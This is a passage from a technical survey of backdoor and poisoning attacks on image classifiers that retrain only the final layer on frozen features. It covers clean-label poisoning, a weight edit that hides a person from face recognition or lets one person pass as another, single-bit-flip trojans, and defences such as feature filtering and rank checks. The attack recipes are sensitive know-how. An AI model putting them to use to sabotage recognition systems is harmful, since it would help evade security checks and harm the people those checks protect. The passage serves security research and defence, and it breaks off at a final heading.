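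By itself, that only shows that an accurate head without the backdoor exists. Clean training contains no triggered pictures, so it doesn't directly push the weights toward that head. According to the formula, the triggered features must also overlap with the clean ones enough for the dot products φ(xᵢ)·δ to be non-zero. Some overlap is likely, because the final features of a ResNet-18 are never negative and many entries are active in pictures of several classes. Min and colleagues also used high learning rates for the head, from 0.3 to 0.7, which would make the effect of this overlap larger.

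The evidence for separability comes mostly from t-SNE plots, which reduce the feature vectors to two dimensions and can distort the distances between groups. The main comparison also shows only the Blended attack. The link between the amount of poisoning and the success of retraining is better supported, since it also appeared with ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and images of German traffic signs.

Poisoning about 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is harder to notice than poisoning 5,000, and it leaves a backdoor that is harder to remove by retraining the head. An attacker who controls the whole training process, as in a latent backdoor, can do even better by training the network to make the features of triggered images match those of clean ones.

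### Feature Shift Tuning

FE-tuning suggests that a cure has to move the features, but a fixed random head costs accuracy. Feature Shift Tuning, the method that Min and colleagues propose, trains the head and the layers below together and penalises any resemblance between the new head and the old one. Starting from a random head, it minimises

ordinary classification error + α⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

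Here w and w_old are the new and old head weights, and ⟨w, w_old⟩ is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. This sum is large when the heads point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite directions. The number α sets the penalty's strength.

The head and the features have to work together, so pushing the head away from its old weights also pushes the features away from their old values. The defender doesn't need an example of the trigger. The old head is a rough record of which features the backdoored network relied on.

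The length of w is fixed because training could otherwise keep lowering the penalty by setting w to −10 times the old weights, then −100 times, and so on, until the penalty outweighed the classification error. With the length fixed, the penalty cannot fall below −α‖w_old‖².

| Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.81% → 0.52% | 94.06% → 93.07% |
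| German traffic signs | 82.13% → 0.41% | 97.40% → 96.17% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.41% → 0.19% | 85.22% → 79.67% |

The CIFAR-10 results took only ten passes through the clean images, and 50 clean images were enough to keep overall attack success below 2%. The loss of 5.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where the network was a pretrained transformer, is more serious. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the method can damage useful pretrained features in large models.

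Feature Shift Tuning also reduced the success rate of Adaptive-Blend from 83.03% to 1.37% on CIFAR-10. This attack mixes triggered features with clean ones to defeat defences that rely on separating them. Adaptive-Blend was designed against other defences, however, so the result doesn't show how well Feature Shift Tuning would work against an attacker who plans for its penalty on the old head.

#### A later test on malware classifiers

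Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) later reported much less encouraging results in *PBP*, which compared several ways of retraining backdoored malware detectors. The trigger makes a malicious program look harmless to the detector. On EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after head-only retraining, FE-tuning or Feature Shift Tuning.

On Android programs, the results of Feature Shift Tuning varied widely with the share of poisoned training examples:

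| Share poisoned | Head only | FE-tuning | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.69% | 70.38% | 81.12% |
| 1% | 99.90% | 97.07% | 98.76% |
| 2% | 98.86% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 100% | 56.09% | 1.90% |

Head-only retraining failed at every poisoning level. Feature Shift Tuning worked only at the two higher levels, so with this attack too, the backdoor was harder to remove when less poison was used.

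These detectors take lists of program properties as input and contain no convolutional layers, so results on them may not carry over to images. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues were also testing competitors to their own defence, which reduced attack success on EMBER to between 15% and 18% and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Still, the failures are too large to dismiss, and they show that the near-zero rates on image datasets don't hold for every kind of backdoor.

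#### Using it before attaching a new head

A developer with a new task can't apply Feature Shift Tuning exactly as Min and colleagues define it. If the old head has 1,000 classes and the new one has ten, their weights have different shapes and the penalty is undefined. The developer could instead clean the network on its original task, using the original head and some clean images from that task, then freeze the layers and train the new head. The developer may not have those images, however. Cleaning the network also changes φ, so any existing heads built on the old features would need retraining.

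## Poisoned training data for the head

Even if the frozen layers have no backdoor, the head can learn something harmful from its own training data. Developers often collect that data from the web or from users, which lets an attacker slip pictures into it. The simplest attack is to add pictures with wrong labels, but anyone who checks the labels can find them. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters a picture slightly and keeps its correct label, so a person checking a poisoned picture of a dog still sees a dog and would label it "dog".

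Some poisoning aims to make a model worse overall. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) examines this for a linear head on frozen layers that the developer can trust. A developer can notice such damage by testing the model on trusted pictures. An attack is harder to notice if it changes the answer for only one picture, or only for pictures with a secret trigger.

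### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, make a head misclassify one chosen test picture, the target t. The attacker also picks a base picture b from the class that the head should wrongly report, and looks for a poison p that minimises

‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

Here p, t and b are pictures, not the probabilities and biases of earlier formulas. The first term is small when the frozen layers give the poison nearly the same features as the target. The second is small when the poison's pixels stay close to the base picture's. The number β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. If β is too large, the poison's features stay far from the target's, and if it is too small, visible traces of the target may appear in the poison.

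The calculation resembles feature matching against a finished model, but the altered picture goes into the training set and the attacker never changes the target.

The head receives only a feature vector and a label. If the poison p and the target t have the same feature vector, so that φ(p) = φ(t), training on the poison with the label "dog" is the same as training on the target with that label. The attacker gets the effect of a wrong label without supplying one. If the two vectors are close but not equal, the margin bound for misleading inputs applies, and the head still assigns the target to the poison's class if its margin for the poison is large enough.

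#### How one point moves the boundary

Suppose a network has two features, the first plotted horizontally and the second vertically. The training data has two dogs, at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two fish, at (4, 0) and (4, 2). The boundary that stays as far as possible from both groups is the vertical line where the first feature equals 2. The target, a new fish at (4.2, 4), lies well to the right of this line, so the head classifies it correctly.

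The attacker now adds a picture that looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", but has features (4, 4). The widest gap between the three dogs and the two fish now runs diagonally, so the boundary turns by 45 degrees and becomes the line where the second feature equals the first minus 1. All five training pictures are on their correct sides, but the target is now on the dogs' side, because its second feature, 4, is greater than 4.2 − 1 = 3.2.

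The attack would fail if the training data had another fish at (4, 6). The poison would then lie exactly between two fish, and no straight line could put it on the dogs' side and both fish on the other. Such arrangements are much rarer when there are more features than training pictures.

#### One poison against a frozen network

Shafahi and colleagues trained a new head on InceptionV3 with 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. They repeated this for 1,099 target images, and the head misclassified every one, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The attack still succeeded every time when each pixel of the poisoned image could change by at most 2 out of 255. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

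The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data, so stopping training early would probably not help.

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that such a perfect result is not generally possible. Their head had 2,048 weights and was trained on 1,801 pictures, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. Their supplement extends this guarantee to more classes by comparing the number of pictures with the total number of weights across all classes. That comparison is too lenient, because each extra class also adds a score that must fit every picture. Still, the attack succeeded on all 100 targets in a three-class test with about 2,700 training pictures, so it can work without the guarantee.

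#### When the features can move

Retraining every layer lets the network fit a poison by changing the poison's features as well as by moving the final decision boundary. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a single poison failed because changes in the lower layers moved its features back among those of its own class. The target's features stayed where they were, and the final boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree.

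To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues made about 50 poisons from different base pictures and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. This made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. With aeroplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for aeroplanes that were already hard for the network to classify.

The two experiments used different networks and pictures, so the gap between one poison and 50 doesn't show exactly how much easier freezing makes the attack. Retraining all layers does make the attack harder because the features move during training, but it doesn't rule out poisoning. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports successful clean-label attacks even on networks trained from random weights.

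### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on knowing φ, because a poison that matches the target in one network may be far from it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore propose the Convex Polytope attack, which uses several poisons to surround the target in feature space instead of making each one match it.

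It relies on a property of linear heads. Let m(x) be the margin of the poisons' class over another class, and suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features:

φ(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ φ(pⱼ), with every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cⱼ = 1

As with the average feature vector in a latent backdoor, the target's margin is then the same weighted average of the poisons' margins:

m(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ m(pⱼ)

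If the head puts every poison in the attacker's class, all the margins on the right are positive, so the target's margin is positive too. For example, if two poisons have margins of 0.5 and 0.3, a target halfway between them has a margin of 0.4, however far it is from them. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target lies outside the region spanned by the poisons, some linear head puts every poison, but not the target, in the attacker's class.

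The attacker doesn't have the developer's network, so they train substitute networks φᵢ and minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

while limiting the change to each pixel. The weights cᵢⱼ can differ between networks. Random dropout during this calculation varies the substitutes further, which makes the poisons more likely to work on an unseen network.

Zhu and colleagues put five poisoned pictures of ships among 500 training pictures, 50 from each CIFAR-10 class, to make a new head classify a particular picture of a frog as a ship. They made the poisoned pictures using 18 substitute networks and tested them on eight others, six of which had the same architecture as a substitute but different weights. The attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of the eight, while the success rate of the feature collision attack did not exceed 50% on any of them.

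#### Bullseye Polytope

The Convex Polytope attack stops improving once the target is just inside the region enclosed by the poisons, where a small difference between networks can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives each of the k poisons a fixed weight of 1/k. The attack then pulls the average of the poisons towards the target, which keeps the target near the centre of the region. Fixing the weights also removes the need to search for them, which was the slowest part of the older method.

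In the same frog-and-ship test, with 800 steps of optimisation, the two attacks compared as follows:

| | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 5 poisons in 500 pictures | 37.25% | 42.5% |
| Success with 10 poisons in 500 pictures | 51.25% | 57.75% |
| Time to make 10 poisons | 603 minutes | 7 minutes |

The gain in speed is much larger than the gain in success. To check that centring matters, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of fixed, unequal weights, and the more unequal sets generally did worse. Across all 90 pairs of classes, a slower version of Bullseye Polytope succeeded 40.83% of the time.

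The mathematical guarantee rarely holds in full on an unseen network. Five points span at most four dimensions of a feature space that has hundreds, so the target will almost never lie exactly in the region they enclose. The heads also classified only about 84% of the pictures in the five-poison sets as ships. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks mostly failed when the training data contained clean frogs very close to the target. Extra poisons help because they can outnumber those frogs.

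### Hiding a trigger

All these attacks change the answer for a picture chosen in advance. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, use collisions to plant a backdoor that works on new pictures. In one of their class pairs, coffeepots and Scottish deerhounds, the attacker pastes a small coloured patch, the trigger, onto pictures of coffeepots. The attacker then alters pictures of deerhounds so that their features approach those of the patched coffeepots, and adds these poisoned pictures to the training data, labelled as deerhounds.

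The patch never appears in the training data. The head learns to label features of that kind "deerhound", and the attacker later triggers the backdoor by pasting the patch onto a coffeepot.

For this to work on unfamiliar coffeepots, the poisons must cover a whole cluster of features. At each step, the method samples new coffeepot images, pastes the patch on them at random positions, pairs each patched image with a nearby poison, and moves the poison closer to that image.

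Saha and colleagues used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and retrained only its final layer on pairs of ImageNet classes. They added the poisoned pictures to 800 clean pictures of the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture, and no pixel in a poisoned picture changed by more than 16 out of 255.

| Poisons added | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with the trigger, hidden-trigger poisons | Accuracy with the trigger, visible patches and wrong labels |
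|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.8% | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 96.1% | 21.4% | 22.3% |

Without poisoning, accuracy on patched pictures was 98.7%, so the patch did not simply cover up the object. Hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective than the older method of pasting it onto mislabelled training pictures. But results varied widely between pairs of classes, with standard deviations of about 15 points.

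With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, the trigger caused the classifier to mislabel images from one chosen class as another 69.3% of the time. The success rate fell to 30.7% when the trigger was used on images from any class, compared with 5% for random guessing.

A larger head offers some protection. Saha and colleagues aimed another set of poisons at AlexNet's last convolutional layer. With the same convolutional features, accuracy on patched pictures was 50.4% when they retrained only the final layer and 64.6% when they retrained all three fully connected layers. The larger head can form a curved boundary, which probably lets it fit the poisons without assigning as much of the space around them to their class. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hidden-trigger attack is ineffective against networks trained from scratch, where the attacker has no fixed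 features to aim at.

### How much depends on the set-up

Most of these success rates come from tests under conditions that favour the attacker. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the attacks roughly as their inventors had tested them, then changed one condition at a time.

Switching to a more common training method with random flips and crops cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 88% to 19.09%. Feature collision's success rate, tested with every layer retrained, fell from 92% to 51%. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-18 cut the hidden-trigger attack's success rate from 69% to 18%. Pretraining on data that differed from the new task's data weakened every attack except Convex Polytope.

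The attacks on single pictures also depended heavily on the exact target file. Flipping the target horizontally reduced feature collision's success to 7%. An attacker who wants a particular car misclassified can't rely on such a poison, because the car will be photographed from a different angle. Aghakhani and colleagues partly solved this by centring the poisons on the average features of five views of the car. This raised success on unseen views by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.56%, without extra poisons.

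#### A common test

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set common rules. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained a linear head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. A second test used TinyImageNet, a larger collection, with a VGG16 network and 250 poisons. No pixel could change by more than 8 out of 255, about a third of what Zhu and colleagues had allowed.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, layers known | CIFAR-10, layers unknown | TinyImageNet, layers known | TinyImageNet, layers unknown |
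|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

Feature collision did far worse here than in the dog-and-fish test, where it succeeded every time. ResNet-18's smaller number of features is one likely reason. It has 512, far fewer than the 2,500 training pictures, so the head is no longer guaranteed to fit every poison. Random flips and crops probably weakened the attack too, because the attacker matched the features of only one version of each poison. A developer who computes each feature vector once and stores it loses that protection.

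The low rates for unknown layers may be partly due to chance. If a clean head misclassified 30% of CIFAR-10 pictures and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign a target to the attacker's class 3.3% of the time. With 100 trials per network, a rate of 7% has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

Aghakhani and colleagues extended the CIFAR-10 test to a ResNet-18 with the same architecture but different weights, and Bullseye Polytope's success fell from 85% to 10%. The attack evidently needs the exact weights, or many good substitutes. If a developer retrains only the head of a public model and the attacker can tell which model it is, the attacker has those weights, so the columns for known layers are the relevant ones.

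### Filtering the data by its features

A poisoned image looks normal to a person, but its features may be unusual for its class. The developer already computes the features to train the head, so checking them adds little work.

*Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) proposes comparing each training picture with its k nearest neighbours in feature space and deleting it unless its label is the most common one among them. For example, the filter deletes a poisoned picture labelled "ship" if most of its neighbours are labelled "frog". In the paper's experiments, the filter found virtually all poisoned pictures from two attacks and removed only a small share of clean ones.

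A simpler filter computes the average feature vector of each class, its centroid, and deletes a fixed share of the pictures farthest from it. Aghakhani and colleagues tested both filters against Bullseye Polytope, again with 500 training pictures:

| Filter | Poisons | Clean pictures deleted | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nearest neighbours | 5 | 21 | 42.5% → 0% |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 10 | 22 | 57.75% → 26.5% |
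| 22 nearest neighbours | 10 | 21 | 57.75% → 0.25% |
| Farthest 10% from centroid | 5 | 45 | 42.5% → 0.25% |
| Farthest 10% from centroid | 10 | 45 | 57.75% → 37.5% |
| Farthest 20% from centroid | 10 | 90 | 57.75% → 0.25% |

The neighbour filter is clearly better. It can stop the attack, but it also removes about 4% of the clean pictures, and these are probably unusual examples that the head could have learned from. The developer has to choose k, the number of neighbours to check for each picture, without knowing how many are poisoned. Each of n poisons has at most n − 1 other poisons near it, so poisons can't make up a majority of the neighbours once k is about 2n.

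The centroid filter works poorly when poisons make up much of a class. When 25 poisons made up half the ships in the training data, deleting 40% of all the pictures reduced attack success only from 75% to 70%. The poisons had probably pulled the centroid towards themselves.

The neighbour filter can also fail. It usually misses the poisons if they outnumber the clean pictures of the target's true class. It also works poorly when the target belongs to none of the classes, such as an intruder who isn't in a face lock's training data. When Aghakhani and colleagues used pictures of flowers as targets, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time with k set to 50. Stopping it required a k above 150, which also removed 45 clean pictures. The attacker did not try to evade the filter in any of these tests.

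Hidden-trigger poisons can be harder to find. Saha and colleagues tried spectral signatures, a filter that looks for pictures that stand out along the main direction in which a class's features vary. They ran the filter on the class that contained the 100 poisons and let it delete 135 of the 900 pictures. Deleting pictures at random would have removed about 15 poisons. The filter removed no poisons in eight of ten class pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last. In most pairs, then, the poisons stood out less than many of the clean pictures.

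How well newer filters work also depends on the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters poisoned data by checking whether different features rank the examples similarly. In tests on models that learn from images paired with text, it lowered the success measure of one attack by 92.86 points, while an older filter, CLIPScore, lowered it by 2.04. Against another attack, the two filters achieved almost the same reduction, 69.72 and 69.54 points. These figures are for training the encoder itself, so they don't show how well either filter would protect a head trained on frozen features.

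Filtering by features also assumes that the frozen layers are trustworthy. If they contain a backdoor, an attacker may already control which pictures have similar features. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) covers the case where developers can trust neither the pretrained encoder nor the new data. Its tests use a three-layer head on a ResNet-18 and include five ways of poisoning the encoder and seven of poisoning the new dataset. Three of the seven dataset attacks are designed to adapt to defences based on detecting poisons in feature space.

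## Faults planted by editing the head's weights

An attacker who can edit the head's weights can plant a fault without poisoning data or changing the layers below. Anyone who publishes a modified copy of a model has this access, and someone who can corrupt the memory of the computer running it has more limited access.

Such an edit is easy to aim at a linear head. If the attacker adds a list of numbers d to the row of weights for class j, the score of class j changes by

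(wⱼ + d)·φ(x) − wⱼ·φ(x) = d·φ(x)

The change is large for images whose features point along d and zero for images whose features are perpendicular to it. With hundreds of features, there are usually directions in which an edit strongly affects a few images and barely affects the rest. The attacker can single out a person or an object only if the frozen layers already distinguish it, so good features make precise sabotage easier.

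Cruder edits are easier to notice. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) describes a 2017 attack that only raises the bias of one class. Raising it adds the same amount to that class's score for every image, so many ordinary images are misclassified too.

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, searched for a subtler change by randomly altering some of the weights in one layer of a network, not necessarily the last. Among the versions that lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points, they kept the one that most often misidentified a chosen impostor as a legitimate user. Zehavi and colleagues put the average success rate of this attack at only about 37%. Their own attack, Weight Surgery, replaces the search with a formula and changes only the last layer.

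### Hiding one person from a face-recognition network

Weight Surgery targets networks that compare faces instead of sorting them into fixed classes. The network turns each photo into a feature vector, and the system reports a match if the angle between two vectors is below a threshold. A border post can compare a photo of a traveller with the one in their passport even though neither was in the training data.

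Such a network outputs a feature vector z instead of class scores. Its last layer is a matrix W that computes z from the output of the layers below. Developers who adapt these networks often retrain only the last layers, so W takes the place of the head here.

The usual measure of the angle is its cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The attack replaces W with PW, where P is a projection:

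P = I − uuᵀ, so that Pz = z − (u·z)u

Here u is a vector of length 1. The projection removes every feature vector's component along u and leaves the rest unchanged. PW is the same size as W, so the edited network has the same architecture as the original.

To hide a person, the attacker sets u to the average direction of that person's feature vectors. Suppose there are three features, and two photos of the person have the vectors (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995). Their cosine is 0.98, so they clearly match. The average direction is the third axis, so the projection sets the third coordinate to zero and leaves (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0). Their cosine is now −1, and the system reports two different people. Only the differences between the photos, such as the pose or the lighting, remain after the edit.

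Two photos of someone else, at (0.995, 0.1, 0) and (0.995, −0.1, 0), also start with a cosine of 0.98. Their third coordinates are already zero, so their cosine stays the same.

A real network has many more features. Zehavi and colleagues used FaceNet, a popular face-recognition network whose feature vectors have 512 entries. With that many dimensions, the vectors of two photos will usually be nearly perpendicular after the projection instead of opposite. If each photo of the hidden person has a component of 0.84 along u and the remainders are perpendicular, the cosine between the two photos' vectors falls from 0.7 to 0, which is still far from a match.

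For everyone else the effect is tiny. If two photos of another person both have a component h along u, the projection changes their cosine from c to c′, where

1 − c′ = (1 − c) / (1 − h²)

For a random direction in 512 dimensions, h² is about 1/512, so a cosine of 0.7 becomes 0.6994. The cosine would fall further for a person whose features happen to lie near u, perhaps a close relative. With h² = 0.3, it would fall to 0.57. An average over thousands of strangers would not reveal this larger drop.

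#### What the tests found

The attacker needs the network's weights and some photos of the person to hide, but no training and no pictures of anybody else. The attack also needs no trigger, so the person doesn't have to wear a sticker or special glasses to stay hidden.

Zehavi and colleagues tried to hide each of the ten celebrities with the most photos in their collection. They computed u from nine tenths of each person's photos and tested on the rest. The edited networks failed to match two photos of the same celebrity 97.02% to 98.31% of the time. The original network was 99.35% accurate on a standard test of 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs, so it failed on at most 1.3% of the matching pairs.

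On that standard test, seven of the ten edits reduced accuracy by less than 0.05 points or not at all, and the worst reduced it by 0.10 points. A loss of 0.05 points is three pairs out of 6,000, so nobody would find the edit by repeating the benchmark.

One network can hold several edits. When Zehavi and colleagues hid all ten celebrities in the same copy, the failure rates were still between 96.39% and 97.81%, and accuracy on other people was 98.87%. They applied each edit without accounting for the earlier ones, so attackers who don't know about each other could also edit the same network.

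### Making two people match

The same method can make the network confuse two people, for example so that one can travel on the other's passport. The attacker sets u to the direction of the difference between the two people's average vectors. If those averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the projection moves both to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and their cosine rises from 0 to 1. A third person's average vector at (0, 0, 1) is unchanged.

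This edit also spreads each person's photos apart, which weakens it. Each of the two averages has half its squared length along u, so h² is 1/2 and the formula above doubles 1 − c for photos of either person. A cosine of 0.8 between two such photos drops to 0.6. The two clusters now overlap, but the combined cluster is wider than either was, and some pairs fall outside the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues compensate by stretching the feature space along the merged direction. Too much stretching would distort other people's features.

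The edited network declared photos of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson to be the same person 98.47% of the time. Three other pairs of dissimilar celebrities gave between 98.14% and 98.46%. Pairs chosen at random did worse, especially on a harder test whose non-matching pairs are people who look alike:

| Pretraining data | Test | Accuracy before any edit | Failure to match one hidden person | Two people confused |
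|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Standard | 99.35% | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Standard | 98.30% | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | Lookalikes | 94.85% | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Lookalikes | 92.75% | 99.53% | 67.52% |

In none of these tests did an edit cost more than 0.19 points of accuracy.

The threshold explains most of the difference between the two tests. To tell lookalikes apart, the system has to require a smaller angle for a match. This makes it harder to pass two people off as one, and slightly easier to make photos of one person fail to match. So a developer who sets the threshold using lookalikes gets some protection against impersonation but none against hiding. All these results come from one architecture with two sets of weights, so they don't show how much the rates vary between designs.

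### Passing as fine-tuning, and the rank check

Zehavi and colleagues point out that such an edit looks like ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker can download a public model, edit its last layer, and upload the result as a version tuned for a special purpose. A user who compares the two files will find that the weights differ only in the last layer, which is the one a developer would normally retrain. Users may also wrongly believe that such a limited change can't contain a complex backdoor.

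Unlike the backdoors in lower layers described earlier, Weight Surgery changes only weights that a legitimate head-only update could also change. Most backdoor tests won't find it either, because they are designed to detect a trigger and Weight Surgery doesn't use one.

The projection does leave a mark on the matrix, however. Since u has length 1,

uᵀPW = (uᵀ − uᵀuuᵀ)W = 0

If you multiply each row of the edited matrix by the matching entry of u and add the results, you get exactly zero. At least one row is therefore a combination of the others, so the matrix's rank, the number of independent rows, drops by one. Training is noisy, so the rows of a trained matrix that nobody has edited almost never cancel like this. For FaceNet, the rank should be 512, and hiding one person reduces it to 511.

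In the three-feature example, the loss would be obvious because the third row of the matrix would contain only zeros. In a real network, u mixes all 512 coordinates, so no row looks unusual. To detect the loss, the developer has to compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, and look for one that is zero up to rounding error. Ten independent edits would normally leave ten such values.

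The rank check requires no photos, no guess about who the target is, and no copy of the original model. It must test for a zero singular value directly, because Zehavi and colleagues found that the other singular values hardly change, so a plot of their distribution would look normal. They also found a variant of the attack that avoids the rank check, so a matrix that passes could still have been edited.

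### One altered bit

The smallest possible edit to a stored weight changes a single bit. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed that flipping one well-chosen bit in the head can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attack, OneFlip, alters the copy of the weights in memory while the model is running.

A full-precision model stores each weight in 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent e, and the other 23 give a fraction m. For a positive weight, the value is

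w = 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

A weight of 0.75 has e = 126 and m = 0.5, since 2⁻¹ × 1.5 = 0.75. If the last bit of the exponent changes from 0 to 1, e becomes 127 and the weight becomes 2⁰ × 1.5 = 1.5. Flipping one bit in the fraction instead would give 0.875, too small a change to be useful. Flipping the first bit of the exponent would give about 2.5 × 10³⁸, which would ruin the network for everyone and reveal the attack.

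Doubling one weight matters only if the feature it multiplies is large. In the example that Li and colleagues use, the feature is 0.1 on an ordinary image, and a trigger raises it to 10. The weight's contribution to the score of the attacker's class is then:

| | Ordinary image (feature 0.1) | Image with the trigger (feature 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight, 0.75 | 0.075 | 7.5 |
| Altered weight, 1.5 | 0.15 | 15 |

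On the ordinary image, the altered bit adds 0.075 to the score for the attacker's class. Under the softmax function, that multiplies the odds of that class against any other by 1.08, which will rarely change the answer. On the image with the trigger, the bit adds 7.5 and multiplies the odds by about 1,800.

The trigger alone would not be reliable, because increasing a feature affects every class's score. If a rival class has a weight of 0.8 on the same feature, the trigger adds 8 to the rival's score and only 7.5 to the score of the attacker's class. After the bit changes, the trigger adds 15 to the score of the attacker's class. Rezaei and Liu also drove one feature very high, but they had to accept whichever class the head then predicted, whereas OneFlip changes the head so that it predicts the attacker's class.

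This is also why the attacker chooses the weight first and then computes a trigger to suit it. An arbitrary sticker might have little effect on the feature which that weight multiplies.

#### Measured results

Li and colleagues tested four networks, including a vision transformer:

| Images and network | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Success, trigger only | Success, altered bit only | Success, both |
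|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 0.16 | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 0.003 | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% |

On average, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06%. Without the trigger, the altered bit has almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, the network put 10.24% of untriggered images in the attacker's class, and 10% of the images belong there.

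Suitable weights are common. In the ten-class head for CIFAR-10, 789 of the 5,120 weights would rise above 1 if a single bit were flipped, including at least 69 for every class. Li and colleagues kept only the candidates that did little damage to accuracy and worked on all 1,024 sample images. The 99.6% therefore applies to a carefully selected bit, and a random memory fault would almost never produce a working backdoor.

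For comparison, they computed a single image pattern meant to make the unaltered model assign any picture to a chosen class. It succeeded between 28.54% and 56.28% of the time, depending on the dataset. Altering the bit therefore adds at least 43 percentage points to the attacker's success rate with the pattern alone.

#### What the attacker must already have

According to George Mason University (2025), where the research was done, an attacker needs the model's exact weights and the ability to run code on the machine that hosts the model. An attacker could have that ability in a cloud data centre where several customers' programs share one computer.

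The first condition is harder to meet for a typical downstream model. Anyone can download its frozen layers, and that was enough for feature matching. OneFlip also requires the weights of the head, which the developer usually keeps private. Widely shared models that include their head are more exposed.

Retraining changes the weights and disrupts the attack, though perhaps not completely. Li and colleagues retrained for up to five more passes, then let the attacker try other bits of the same weights. Average success was close to chance, for example 13.3% on CIFAR-10, but the best combination of bits on each dataset still worked about 99% of the time or more. That best case is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker who has lost access to the exact weights can't easily tell which of the many combinations will work and would have to find it by trial and error on a live system.

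Li and colleagues conclude that the practical risk remains low, because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get a program onto the right machine.

### Models with quantised weights

Many models on phones and small devices are quantised, which means that they store each weight as a small integer, often of eight bits, together with a scale Δ that many weights share. If b₇ to b₀ are the bits, the weight is

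w = Δ × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀)

The stored value has no exponent, so flipping one bit adds or subtracts a fixed amount, at most 128Δ, rather than scaling the weight. With Δ = 0.005, for example, a weight of 0.1 is stored as 20. Changing the bit worth 64 from 0 to 1 raises the stored value to 84 and the weight to 0.42.

Earlier attacks on quantised models needed more than one such change. According to *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attack named TBT had to alter 84 bits in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and a later one, ProFlip, had to alter 12. *Deep TROJ* (2024) notes that, until then, attacks on running models had mostly corrupted the last classification layer.

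Li, Luo and Zeng (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, reduced the number of altered bits to one. Their attack, SoleFlip, pairs one flipped bit in a quantised model with a trigger. Across CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house-number photos, it succeeded 98.9% of the time on average, with an average loss of clean accuracy of 0.0%. Storing weights as small integers limits how much a single weight can change, but evidently not enough to prevent this attack.

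An attacker who also trains the model can prepare it for a later attack. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) describes a model that behaves normally when released but becomes malicious when only about one bit is changed. Tests before deployment don't reveal the problem because the change hasn't been made yet. This attack is narrower than OneFlip because the altered model misclassifies one specific image rather than every image with a trigger.

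### Whether real memory chips allow such precision

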